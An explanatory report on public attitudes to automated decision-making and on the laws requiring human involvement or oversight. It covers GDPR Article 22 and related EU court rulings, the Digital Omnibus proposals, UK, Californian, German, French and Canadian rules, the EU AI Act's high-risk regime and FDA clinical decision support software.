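Friis and Riley found that 70% of occupations lacked majority support for automation before respondents imagined an AI that performed better at lower cost, and 42% still lacked it afterwards. Unless some occupations lost majority support, only about two in five of those without it gained it. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that, for most occupations, resistance to AI comes from performance concerns that fade as the technology improves.

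Principled objections don't explain all the rest. Even if all the repugnant occupations are among the 42%, about 30% of all occupations had neither majority support nor a clearly repugnant score. The article on SUFE's website mentions nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers as jobs people wouldn't want automated just because the technology improved. Some respondents may not have believed in the imaginary AI. Others may have worried about bakers losing their jobs, which is neither a concern about performance nor a belief that only humans should bake. A middling score can also come from a public split between people who don't mind automation at all and people who would never accept it.

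The survey is large, but each occupation received only about 25 ratings. If individual scores for a job typically differ from their average by 1.7 points, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points in each direction, so a job with an average of 4.5 would not count as repugnant. With more respondents per job, some of the ambivalent occupations would probably move into one of the clearer groups, and the 12% could grow. Counting majorities also hides how far opinion moved, because a job that goes from 48% to 52% support counts the same as one that goes from 10% to 90%.

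Friis and Riley's respondents rated each job twice, so they could see that the imagined AI had improved and may have felt that their answers should change too. In Bigman and Gray's experiments, the machine's success rate strongly affected people's judgments when they compared it directly with a doctor's, but had no effect when they judged one decision-maker alone. The rise from 30% to 58% may therefore overstate how people would react to a better machine if they had not also rated a worse one. Friis and Riley also changed quality and cost together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

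It is also unclear what respondents imagined for some jobs. Most people can picture software that files documents faster than a clerk, but it is harder to say what outperforming a priest would mean. Respondents who can't picture it may reject the machine because they still think it would do the job badly. Some objections that look principled could therefore be doubts about performance that a one-sentence description failed to remove. The statement that a job should stay off-limits however advanced AI becomes handles this better, because its wording sets performance aside.

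People may accept a machine for one task in an occupation and not for another. Friis and Riley give fraud examiners as an example of a job that AI could do but that people resist automating on moral grounds, yet most Americans in the Pew survey wanted AI to help search for fraud. Downes and colleagues found similar distinctions among academics and communications professionals. One academic would use AI to get key points for a lecture but not to write all of it, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Majority support for automating an occupation therefore doesn't mean that people would let a machine make every decision in it.

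Riley cautions that the answers are hypothetical and that respondents were not asked whether they would accept the automation of their own jobs. People may object more when it happens. Resistance also protects some workers more than others, because it is strongest in occupations that tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately many White people and women. If legislators reserved jobs for humans wherever the public objected, they would protect therapists more than cashiers.

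### Opponents who say they won't change their minds

Averages can hide a minority who would oppose AI however well it worked. *Performance or Principle* classifies occupations, but *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a psychology preprint, examines individual opponents. Across two studies of four uses of AI, most participants weren't opposed, but most of those who were said they would remain so even if AI proved beneficial. People who opposed one use also tended to oppose the others, which suggests a general moral attitude to AI more than separate judgments about how well each system works.

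This is some evidence that principled opponents exist, but people give up nothing by saying in a survey that no benefit would change their minds. Bigman and Gray's 28% faced a harder test, because they had to choose a doctor with a specific record that was much worse than the machine's, though the child was imaginary. Neither result gives a general figure for principled opposition. The share would probably be smaller for a loan than for a child's surgery, and it depends on how much better the machine is.

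Some people may want a human to decide because it serves their own interests, rather than for accuracy or on principle. Liu, Häubl and Castelo (2026) report their finding in the title of a forthcoming paper, *Consumers with Weaker Applications Are Less Receptive to Algorithmic Evaluation*. An applicant who expects to fall below the cut-off has good reason to prefer a loan officer who might make an exception. A more accurate machine could be worse for that applicant because it would be less likely to approve the loan by mistake.

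## When does the law let a person refuse an automated decision?

Borrowers may want a loan officer because they distrust the software or hope for a lenient answer, but they can insist on one only if the law gives them that right. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a "right not to be subject to" certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although its wording suggests a right that people have to claim. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. A company that has no valid exception therefore breaks the law with its first automated refusal.

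### What Article 22 covers

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, the prohibition on automated decisions applies only when a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or significantly affects the person.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or status, for example by cancelling a contract or awarding child benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions that Article 22 covers: automatically refusing an online credit application, and recruiting online without any human intervention. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that targeted advertising usually has too little effect for Article 22 to apply, but that it might apply if a company repeatedly advertised high-interest loans to someone it knew was in financial difficulty.

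Most disputes are about whether a decision was "solely" automated, because companies can nearly always point to an employee who was involved somehow. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case about four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

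The court expected Uber to prove that its reviewers influenced its decisions. Placing the burden on Uber is sensible, since a driver can't see how it makes decisions.

### The three exceptions

Article 22 allows fully automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
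- The person has explicitly consented.

If a company relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

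Consent is the only exception that lets someone refuse an automated decision in advance. Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people are free to withhold it, so a bank that relies on it should normally offer another way to apply. Under the contract exception, the applicant receives the automated decision first and can then ask for a human to intervene. Under the legal exception, the person's options depend on what the legislature wrote.

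Article 22 doesn't specify how much time the human reviewer must spend on the case or what would justify a different answer. It guarantees that someone will reconsider the refusal, but the ski instructor would still have to persuade that person that her winter income counts.

### When a credit score is the decision

Banks often buy scores from another company, which makes it harder to say who decides. TLT's *SCHUFA case* describes how a German bank refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ, based on a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for information about her data and asked it to delete some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

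If only the bank had made a decision, OQ would have had little protection. She could have asked the bank how it reached its decision, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by treating the score itself as a decision.

In applying the three conditions, the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating how likely someone is to repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. To assess the effect on OQ, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. It concluded that a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

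This reasoning prevents companies from avoiding Article 22 by dividing a decision between them. The credit agency has made an automated decision if the bank employee who sends the refusal nearly always follows its score. SCHUFA must therefore qualify for one of the article's exceptions itself. The contract exception is an awkward fit for a credit agency, because the loan contract is between the applicant and the bank. Consent is also a problem, because few applicants could get a loan without a score.

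The ruling didn't ban credit scores. The Court sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. The Court also didn't set a percentage for how often a lender must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off clearly does. One that lends to a third of low scorers after reading their files probably doesn't, but many lenders will be somewhere in between.

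The ruling is about scores that one company passes to another. The ski instructor's bank uses its own tool, so her case depends, as the Uber case did, on whether the officer had any real part in the decision.

### What an explanation has to contain

People can contest a decision effectively only if they know how it was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice set out what a company has to tell them. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay, and she wanted to know why.

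The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could say how far different personal data would have changed the result. The ski instructor's bank, for example, might tell her that she would have passed with twelve months of statements instead of three, so she would know what to bring to the review.

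An applicant can learn from this kind of explanation what would have changed the result, but not whether the lender had good reason to use the information it did. Someone who learns that a different postcode would have got her the loan still has to argue that postcodes shouldn't count.

Companies often reply that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that they must then give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. Austrian law had generally denied people access if it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court found that incompatible with the GDPR.

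The two rulings work together because the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a decision applies at least to the decisions that Article 22 covers. When the Court classed a score as a decision, it also gave applicants a way to make the credit agency explain the score.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The article now gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with three exceptions. The new text would instead say that such decisions are allowed only in those three situations. But a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

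The campaign group EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. The new opening words alone would probably not cause this, since companies would still need one of the three exceptions, though they might lead courts to read the exceptions more generously. The change to the contract exception matters more. Today, a lender who says automation is necessary must answer the objection that a loan officer could do the job equally well. Under the proposal, that objection would no longer be enough to defeat the lender's claim.

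Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposals to four past workplace cases, including Uber's. They argue that Uber would have been in a stronger position because it could have claimed that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. The institute is part of the labour movement and the study is a thought experiment, but this conclusion follows closely from the proposals' wording.

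The member states have rejected half of the Commission's idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure from an early compromise text in the Council, where governments negotiate. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper from April, confirms that several governments wanted to keep the prohibition with limited exemptions. But the paper also keeps the more permissive reading of the contract exception, under which automation would not have to be the only possible way to make the decision. This reading is in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, restores the "right not to be subject" and retains the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision.

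The package could also make evidence harder to get. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection, such as preparing an employment dispute. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an official opinion on the proposal recommended that refusals depend instead on whether the person making the request has an abusive intention. The Council took that approach in its May draft and expects the company to demonstrate the intention. This would be much better for people like the Uber drivers, who had a good reason to ask for their data.

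None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed on their position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February. Negotiations between the institutions can't start until then, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament may be more protective of Article 22 than the governments. A joint committee draft from June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions that the civil liberties committee had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

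### Britain and California

Britain has already loosened its rules more than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. For most automated decisions with significant effects, companies no longer need one of the three exceptions. They need only a lawful reason to use the data, as they do for any other processing. The strict limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

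People in Britain keep most of the rights that apply after an automated decision is made. The company must tell them about the decision, let them comment on it, have a person intervene if they ask, and let them contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. If the ski instructor applied to a British bank, the bank could let software refuse her without showing that automation was necessary. She could still ask for a person to look at the refusal, so the change might make little difference to her. It matters more to people who never ask, because the old rule limited how many automated decisions they faced.

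California's rules come closer to a right to refuse in advance. Regulations that its privacy agency completed in 2025 let consumers opt out when a business uses automated technology to make a "significant decision" about them. The term covers decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The Dutch court expected much the same of Uber's reviewers.

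But a business doesn't have to let consumers opt out if they can appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. So the business chooses whether its customers can refuse the software beforehand or only challenge its decision afterwards. It also doesn't have to offer an opt-out for some decisions about hiring, admissions and work assignments, if the technology works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. And California's privacy law exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of what a bank holds about a loan applicant. These rules might therefore protect the ski instructor less than they would a tenant or a patient.

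### Suspending a platform worker

For people who work through apps, the EU has a stricter rule than Article 22. Its Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. The rule also protects self-employed workers. It has no exception for contracts or consent, so a platform can't avoid it by adding a clause to its terms of service.

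Software may still flag suspected fraud and recommend a suspension. The directive requires platforms to have enough people overseeing their systems, with the training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects these employees from dismissal or discipline for using that authority; reviewers who fear for their jobs are unlikely to contradict the software often.

The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. Two weeks is a long time for a driver who lives on this week's fares, which is a good argument for involving a human before the account is closed.

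The directive also limits what Uber could gain from a new Article 22. Even if automated fraud detection counted as necessary for its contracts, a human would still have to decide whether to deactivate a driver. The change could matter more for decisions the directive lets software make, such as who gets which job.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline can't simply rely on it against a platform in court. Until the national law is in place, the driver is left with Article 22 and existing employment law.

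### Decisions by public authorities

People can't switch to another tax office if they dislike how theirs makes decisions. The GDPR largely leaves it to legislatures to decide when public bodies can automate decisions, because its second exception lets a law authorise automation. Germany, France and Canada, which is outside the GDPR, have each set different limits.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has a margin of assessment when it must judge whether a vague legal term fits the facts and courts only partly review that judgment.

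Registering a car can meet this test, because an applicant with the right documents and insurance is entitled to registration. Permission to put café tables on a pavement typically doesn't, because an official has to weigh the café's interest against that of pedestrians. Software could produce an answer in both cases, but the law gives the café decision to an authority that is supposed to consider the circumstances, which a program applying a fixed formula wouldn't do.

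The rule restricts only full automation, so an official may approve a program's suggestion about the café tables. Separate provisions for tax and social security offices allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. These provisions don't mention discretion, but they require the office to consider relevant facts from the person that the automated process would miss. The ski instructor needed this kind of protection from her bank.

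In 2018, the French parliament amended the 1978 data protection law to let public bodies base more individual decisions on algorithms alone. Senators challenged the change before the Constitutional Council, partly because a self-learning algorithm might apply rules that the administration itself didn't know. The Council upheld the law but set conditions. The administration must tell people that it used an algorithm and let them appeal to it, and it can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm also can't use sensitive data.

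The Council added that the authority must control the system well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the system handled their case. An authority therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

This still allows some machine learning. An authority could train a model, test it, approve it and leave it unchanged while it is in use. But it would still have to explain individual results in detail, and with a large neural network that may be the harder condition to meet. A German authority, by contrast, is not allowed to fully automate a discretionary decision, even with a simple program that everyone understands.

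**Canada classifies automated decision systems by the consequences of their decisions.** The federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete a questionnaire about each system and publish the result. The answers place the system on one of four levels, ranging from decisions with little or no impact, whose effects are brief and reversible, to decisions with very serious and irreversible effects.

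Software may decide without direct human involvement on the two lower levels, but the two upper levels require people to be involved at specific points and a human to make the final decision. This seems closer to what the public cares about than the German test, because a legal rule can leave no discretion and still decide whether a family loses its income. The weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and a low score saves it money. The directive is also an internal government policy that sets rules for departments but doesn't give the people affected a general right to demand human involvement.

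### Granting and refusing

Few people want to contest a decision that gives them what they asked for, and the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 reflected this. It let companies automate a contract decision if they granted the person's request, but required safeguards, such as a chance to be heard, if they refused it. The GDPR dropped this distinction, so Article 22 covers both approvals and refusals. The data protection authorities' guidelines list both the granting and the denial of child benefit as examples of a legal effect.

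A government that wants to pay a benefit automatically therefore needs a legal basis even if every recipient is pleased. Austria has paid family allowance this way since 2015. After a birth, the registry office sends the data to the tax office, whose system pays the allowance without an application if it finds that the family qualifies. If information is missing, the office writes to the parents. This is an easy case for automation because the conditions are clear and the authorities already hold most of the facts, so requiring a human decision would mainly delay payment.

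Other rules still treat refusals more strictly than approvals. German data protection law gives insurers more freedom to automate when they grant a claim in full. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Canada's directive requires departments to explain decisions that deny a benefit or service, and the duty is stronger at higher impact levels. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make the decision when an account is closed, but not when one is opened.

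Canada's immigration department uses software that can find routine applicants eligible for a visitor visa but can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer then checks whether there are other grounds to keep the eligible applicants out. This gives officers more time for difficult cases, but the software can still influence refusals, because officers may read a file with more suspicion if they know the software didn't find the applicant eligible.

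It can also be hard to say whether a decision is a grant. A bank may approve a loan at a high interest rate, or a welfare office may award half the benefit, and the applicant gets less than she hoped for. If a course has only a hundred places, each automatic admission leaves one fewer for everybody else. If software grants a benefit by mistake, the authority may demand the money back after the recipient has spent it. That demand is an adverse decision, even though it results from a grant.

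## How does the EU AI Act decide which systems need human oversight?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system by the use its provider (usually the company that developed it) intends for it. Software that ranks job applicants is in the same class whether a recruiter reads every application or none. A company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by giving an employee a real part in the decision, but it can't avoid the AI Act that way.

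The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, but only under strict conditions that include human oversight. For some other systems, such as chatbots, companies mainly have to disclose the use of AI. The Act leaves the many remaining systems, such as spam filters, mostly unregulated. Because the oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems, a provider saves money and effort by keeping its system out of that class.

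### Banned practices

Article 5 bans nine practices, by the Commission's count. They include social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, recognising emotions in workplaces and schools, and using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics. Harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and indiscriminately collecting face images to build recognition databases are also banned. Police may not use real-time facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, avert a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or find suspects in serious crimes. The ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.

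Human approval doesn't generally make a banned practice lawful. Except for medical or safety reasons, an employer may not use software to read employees' emotions, even if a manager checks every result. The ban on crime prediction is a partial exception. It covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, so police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

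### The high-risk list

The European Commission's *Article 6*, a copy of the Act's classification rules, gives two ways for a system to be high-risk. One is through product safety law. AI is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs a safety check by an outside body under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The AI in a surgical robot is an example.

The other way is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. The table summarises the list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*.

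| Area | What the list covers |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive characteristics, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic, digital infrastructure, water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education | Admission, grading, deciding what level of education someone can get, detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Hiring, terms of work, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits, monitoring performance |
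| Essential services | Granting and withdrawing public benefits and services, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, prioritising emergency calls and patients |
| Law enforcement | Assessing who may become a victim or an offender, lie detection, judging evidence, profiling during investigations |
| Migration and borders | Lie detection, assessing the risk a traveller poses, examining asylum, visa and residence applications, identifying people |
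| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, influencing elections and votes |

Annex III covers the scoring tool that the ski instructor's bank uses to evaluate her creditworthiness. It excludes software used to detect financial fraud, even though that software may examine the same bank statements. Americans made a similar distinction in the polls. Annex III also leaves out car and home insurance, and software that only checks whether a traveller's face matches her passport.

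### Exemptions for minor tasks

A system on the list isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. Under Article 6(3), a provider can claim this exemption for a system that does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
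- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these rules by 2 February 2026. It opened a consultation on a draft on 19 May, according to the law firm William Fry's briefing *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. Software in a visa office may scan documents, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels a document "less useful", hides it or suggests what the official should do next. In a benefits office, software may show an official the relevant law and internal guidance, but it may not recommend an outcome.

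So a system can be exempt if it gathers facts, but not if it recommends an answer. This distinction makes sense in most cases, although a program that only fetched three months of the ski instructor's bank statements might well be exempt.

Providers can't get around the rule by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If the parts together materially influence decisions about individuals, the European Commission treats them as one system.

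A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its task. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The rule is probably this strict because a profile is already a judgment about someone, so whoever makes the next decision doesn't start with neutral information. Simply sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it doesn't involve a prediction or assessment.

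Profiling can make a system high-risk even when the person profiled isn't the one seeking the job or benefit. In one of the draft's examples, software checks whether recruiters depart from their company's usual hiring pattern. That check could qualify for the exemption, but the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. Before they sell the system, they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the documentation and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Legislators simplified the registration in 2026, and providers no longer have to include a short summary of their reasons. Journalists and campaigners will therefore find it harder to spot weak claims for exemption.

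### A CV-ranking tool

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job. It buys a tool that scores each CV against the job description and shows a recruiter the 20 highest-scoring applicants.

Article 5 doesn't ban tools that rank CVs, though such a tool would probably be illegal if it also tried to read applicants' emotions in video interviews. Annex III lists the analysis and filtering of job applications, and the exemption for some listed systems doesn't apply because the tool profiles applicants, using their personal data to predict how well each would do the job. The tool is therefore high-risk, even if the vendor requires a recruiter to approve the shortlist. In a European Commission example, recruiters are free to override a tool's rankings, but the tool is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions.

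Recruitment tools that schedule interviews or confirm an applicant's professional licence are exempt, as are tools that organise CVs in a database for recruiters to search. A tool that takes a recruiter's criteria and returns a shortlist is high-risk. Searching the database for "five years' experience" may produce much the same names, so vendors and authorities will probably disagree about how to classify some tools. Software that helps an applicant tailor her own CV isn't on the list of high-risk uses, because she uses it herself and the employer has no control over it.

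### What the vendor must build

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following:

The recruiter must be able to understand what the tool can and can't do, interpret its scores correctly and notice when something goes wrong. If the tool is unreliable for people who have taken career breaks, the vendor should tell the employer. The recruiter would also need a way to see that such applicants rarely reach the top 20.

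The Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, as something overseers should stay aware of, especially when a system gives people information or recommendations. A vendor might respond with training material or an on-screen warning. But a recruiter who knows that people trust rankings too much can still make the same mistake with the ranking in front of them.

The recruiter must be able to disregard, override or reverse the tool's output, or not use the tool at all. So she must be able to invite an applicant ranked 21st, or even 390th. A tool that deleted every application below the top 20 would hardly meet this requirement.

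The system needs a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This is a serious engineering problem for a surgical robot. A tool that screens CVs is easy to stop, but the employer then needs enough recruiters to read 400 applications.

None of this obliges the recruiter to look at the other 380 applicants. The Act requires that capable people can oversee a high-risk system and intervene, but it doesn't generally require a human to make each decision. Article 22 of the GDPR governs whether the tool may reject those 380 people by itself.

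### What the employer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer that uses such a system to shortlist job applicants would break this rule if it assigned oversight to an intern with no authority to change the shortlist.

The employer must also follow the vendor's instructions and monitor how the tool performs. If it has reason to think the tool poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use of the tool. If it controls the input data, it must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them. Under Article 86, someone significantly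 affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the tool's role, even if a human made the decision.

The Act doesn't limit how many applications a recruiter may handle in a day or specify how often she should disagree with the ranking. It also lacks the Platform Work Directive's explicit protection against dismissal for people who override the software. A recruiter may have formal authority to overrule the tool but still worry about her manager's reaction if she does so every week. Experiments can test whether people in her position use their authority well.

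### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically from a distance, by comparing their face, gait or other biometric data with a database. Article 14 forbids a deployer to act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If the law allowed a football stadium to compare visitors' faces with a list of banned fans, two people would have to check each identification before stewards turned anyone away.

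The Act's recitals give the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason for this rule. They also say that one of the two people can be the system's operator, and that automatically logging both checks can be enough. The rule does not clearly prevent the second person from knowing that the first has already agreed, and the second check may add little if they do know.

If EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, they can lift it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. A mistake by one of these authorities can lead to an arrest or a deportation, which is more serious than being wrongly kept out of a football stadium. The exception therefore covers some of the cases where a second opinion would be most valuable.

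Police also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based *solely* on the output of such a system. This limit and the two-person rule are rare cases in which the Act requires people to take part in an individual decision. But the two-person rule covers only identification and doesn't govern what the stewards or the police do with the person they have identified.

### The delay until 2027 and 2028

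The high-risk duties don't apply to anyone yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under Annex I, they will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation did not change the text of Articles 14 and 26.

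It also added the two bans on sexual images, which the Commission counts as one, to Article 5. These bans are about what a system produces and have little to do with who makes decisions.

Another change weakens a general duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

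The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. According to the recitals, member states were also slow to set up enforcement authorities, and keeping the original date could have significantly increased companies' costs. The missing standards are a problem for vendors because the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system leaves a lot open to interpretation.

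Critics object that systems sold before the deadline may escape the rules permanently, and the text largely supports them. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market or in use before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act contained a similar clause, but companies now have 16 more months to use it for Annex III systems.

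The European Parliament and Council also made clear that the date of the first sale applies to every later copy of the same type and model. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of its CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to new employers in 2030, as long as the design stays the same. Those employers wouldn't have the duties in Article 26 either.

How many systems stay exempt depends on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the model behind a ranking tool presumably counts, but it is less clear whether retraining the same model on newer CVs does. Vendors update software often, so many systems may lose their exemption within a few years. Until then, a vendor has a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the tool fairer.

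Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so a welfare office can't keep an old eligibility tool outside the Act forever. A private bank might be able to keep its old scoring tool outside the Act. The ski instructor would still have her rights under the GDPR and the consumer credit directive, which don't depend on when the bank acquired its software.

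### What the list leaves out

The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explains in a recital that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force, and that national security remains the responsibility of member states. The Act therefore doesn't require an army to give officers who use a targeting system the powers that Article 14 gives a recruiter. The Act does apply if the police adopt the same system for police work.

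Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. Legislators intend to add corresponding requirements to those laws later. In 2026 they moved machinery into this group and required the Commission to add equivalent rules to machinery law by August 2028.

The Act also covers only AI. Its recitals exclude software that just carries out rules written by people, so a program that applies a fixed formula to a benefit claim may need no human oversight under the Act, even if it refuses the claim. A self-learning system that only recommended the same refusal would be high-risk. If the simple program decides alone while an official checks the AI's recommendation, the Act requires oversight where the claimant needs it less.

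Annex III also leaves out some private decisions, such as a landlord's choice of tenant, though a tool that evaluates whether an applicant can pay the rent might count as credit scoring. California's rules on automated decisions explicitly cover housing.

The recitals justify the list mainly by what people stand to lose and how little power they have to prevent it. People who apply for benefits typically depend on them and are in a weak position relative to the authority. Police work involves a large imbalance of power and can deprive someone of their liberty. Tools for hiring and managing workers can affect careers and livelihoods and perpetuate past discrimination. These arguments are about risk, and they would be weaker if the systems became reliably fair and accurate. The recital on courts goes further, stating that the final decision must remain human.

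The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. It must consider, among other things, whether people can reasonably opt out of the result, whether the harm is reversible, and whether a human can override the system. Religious advice and matchmaking fit none of the eight areas, and by these criteria they would be weak candidates even if legislators added areas to cover them.

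## Which medical decisions must a clinician make?

The EU AI Act puts a system in the same class no matter how much of the decision a person makes. Under American law, however, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might not regulate some medical software as a medical device if a doctor can check its reasoning.

### Software that a doctor can check

In 2016, Congress excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers don't have to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains which software qualifies. It must meet four conditions:

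- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces and genetic sequences.
- It works with medical information such as diagnoses, lab results and treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, and its maker doesn't intend it to replace or direct that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

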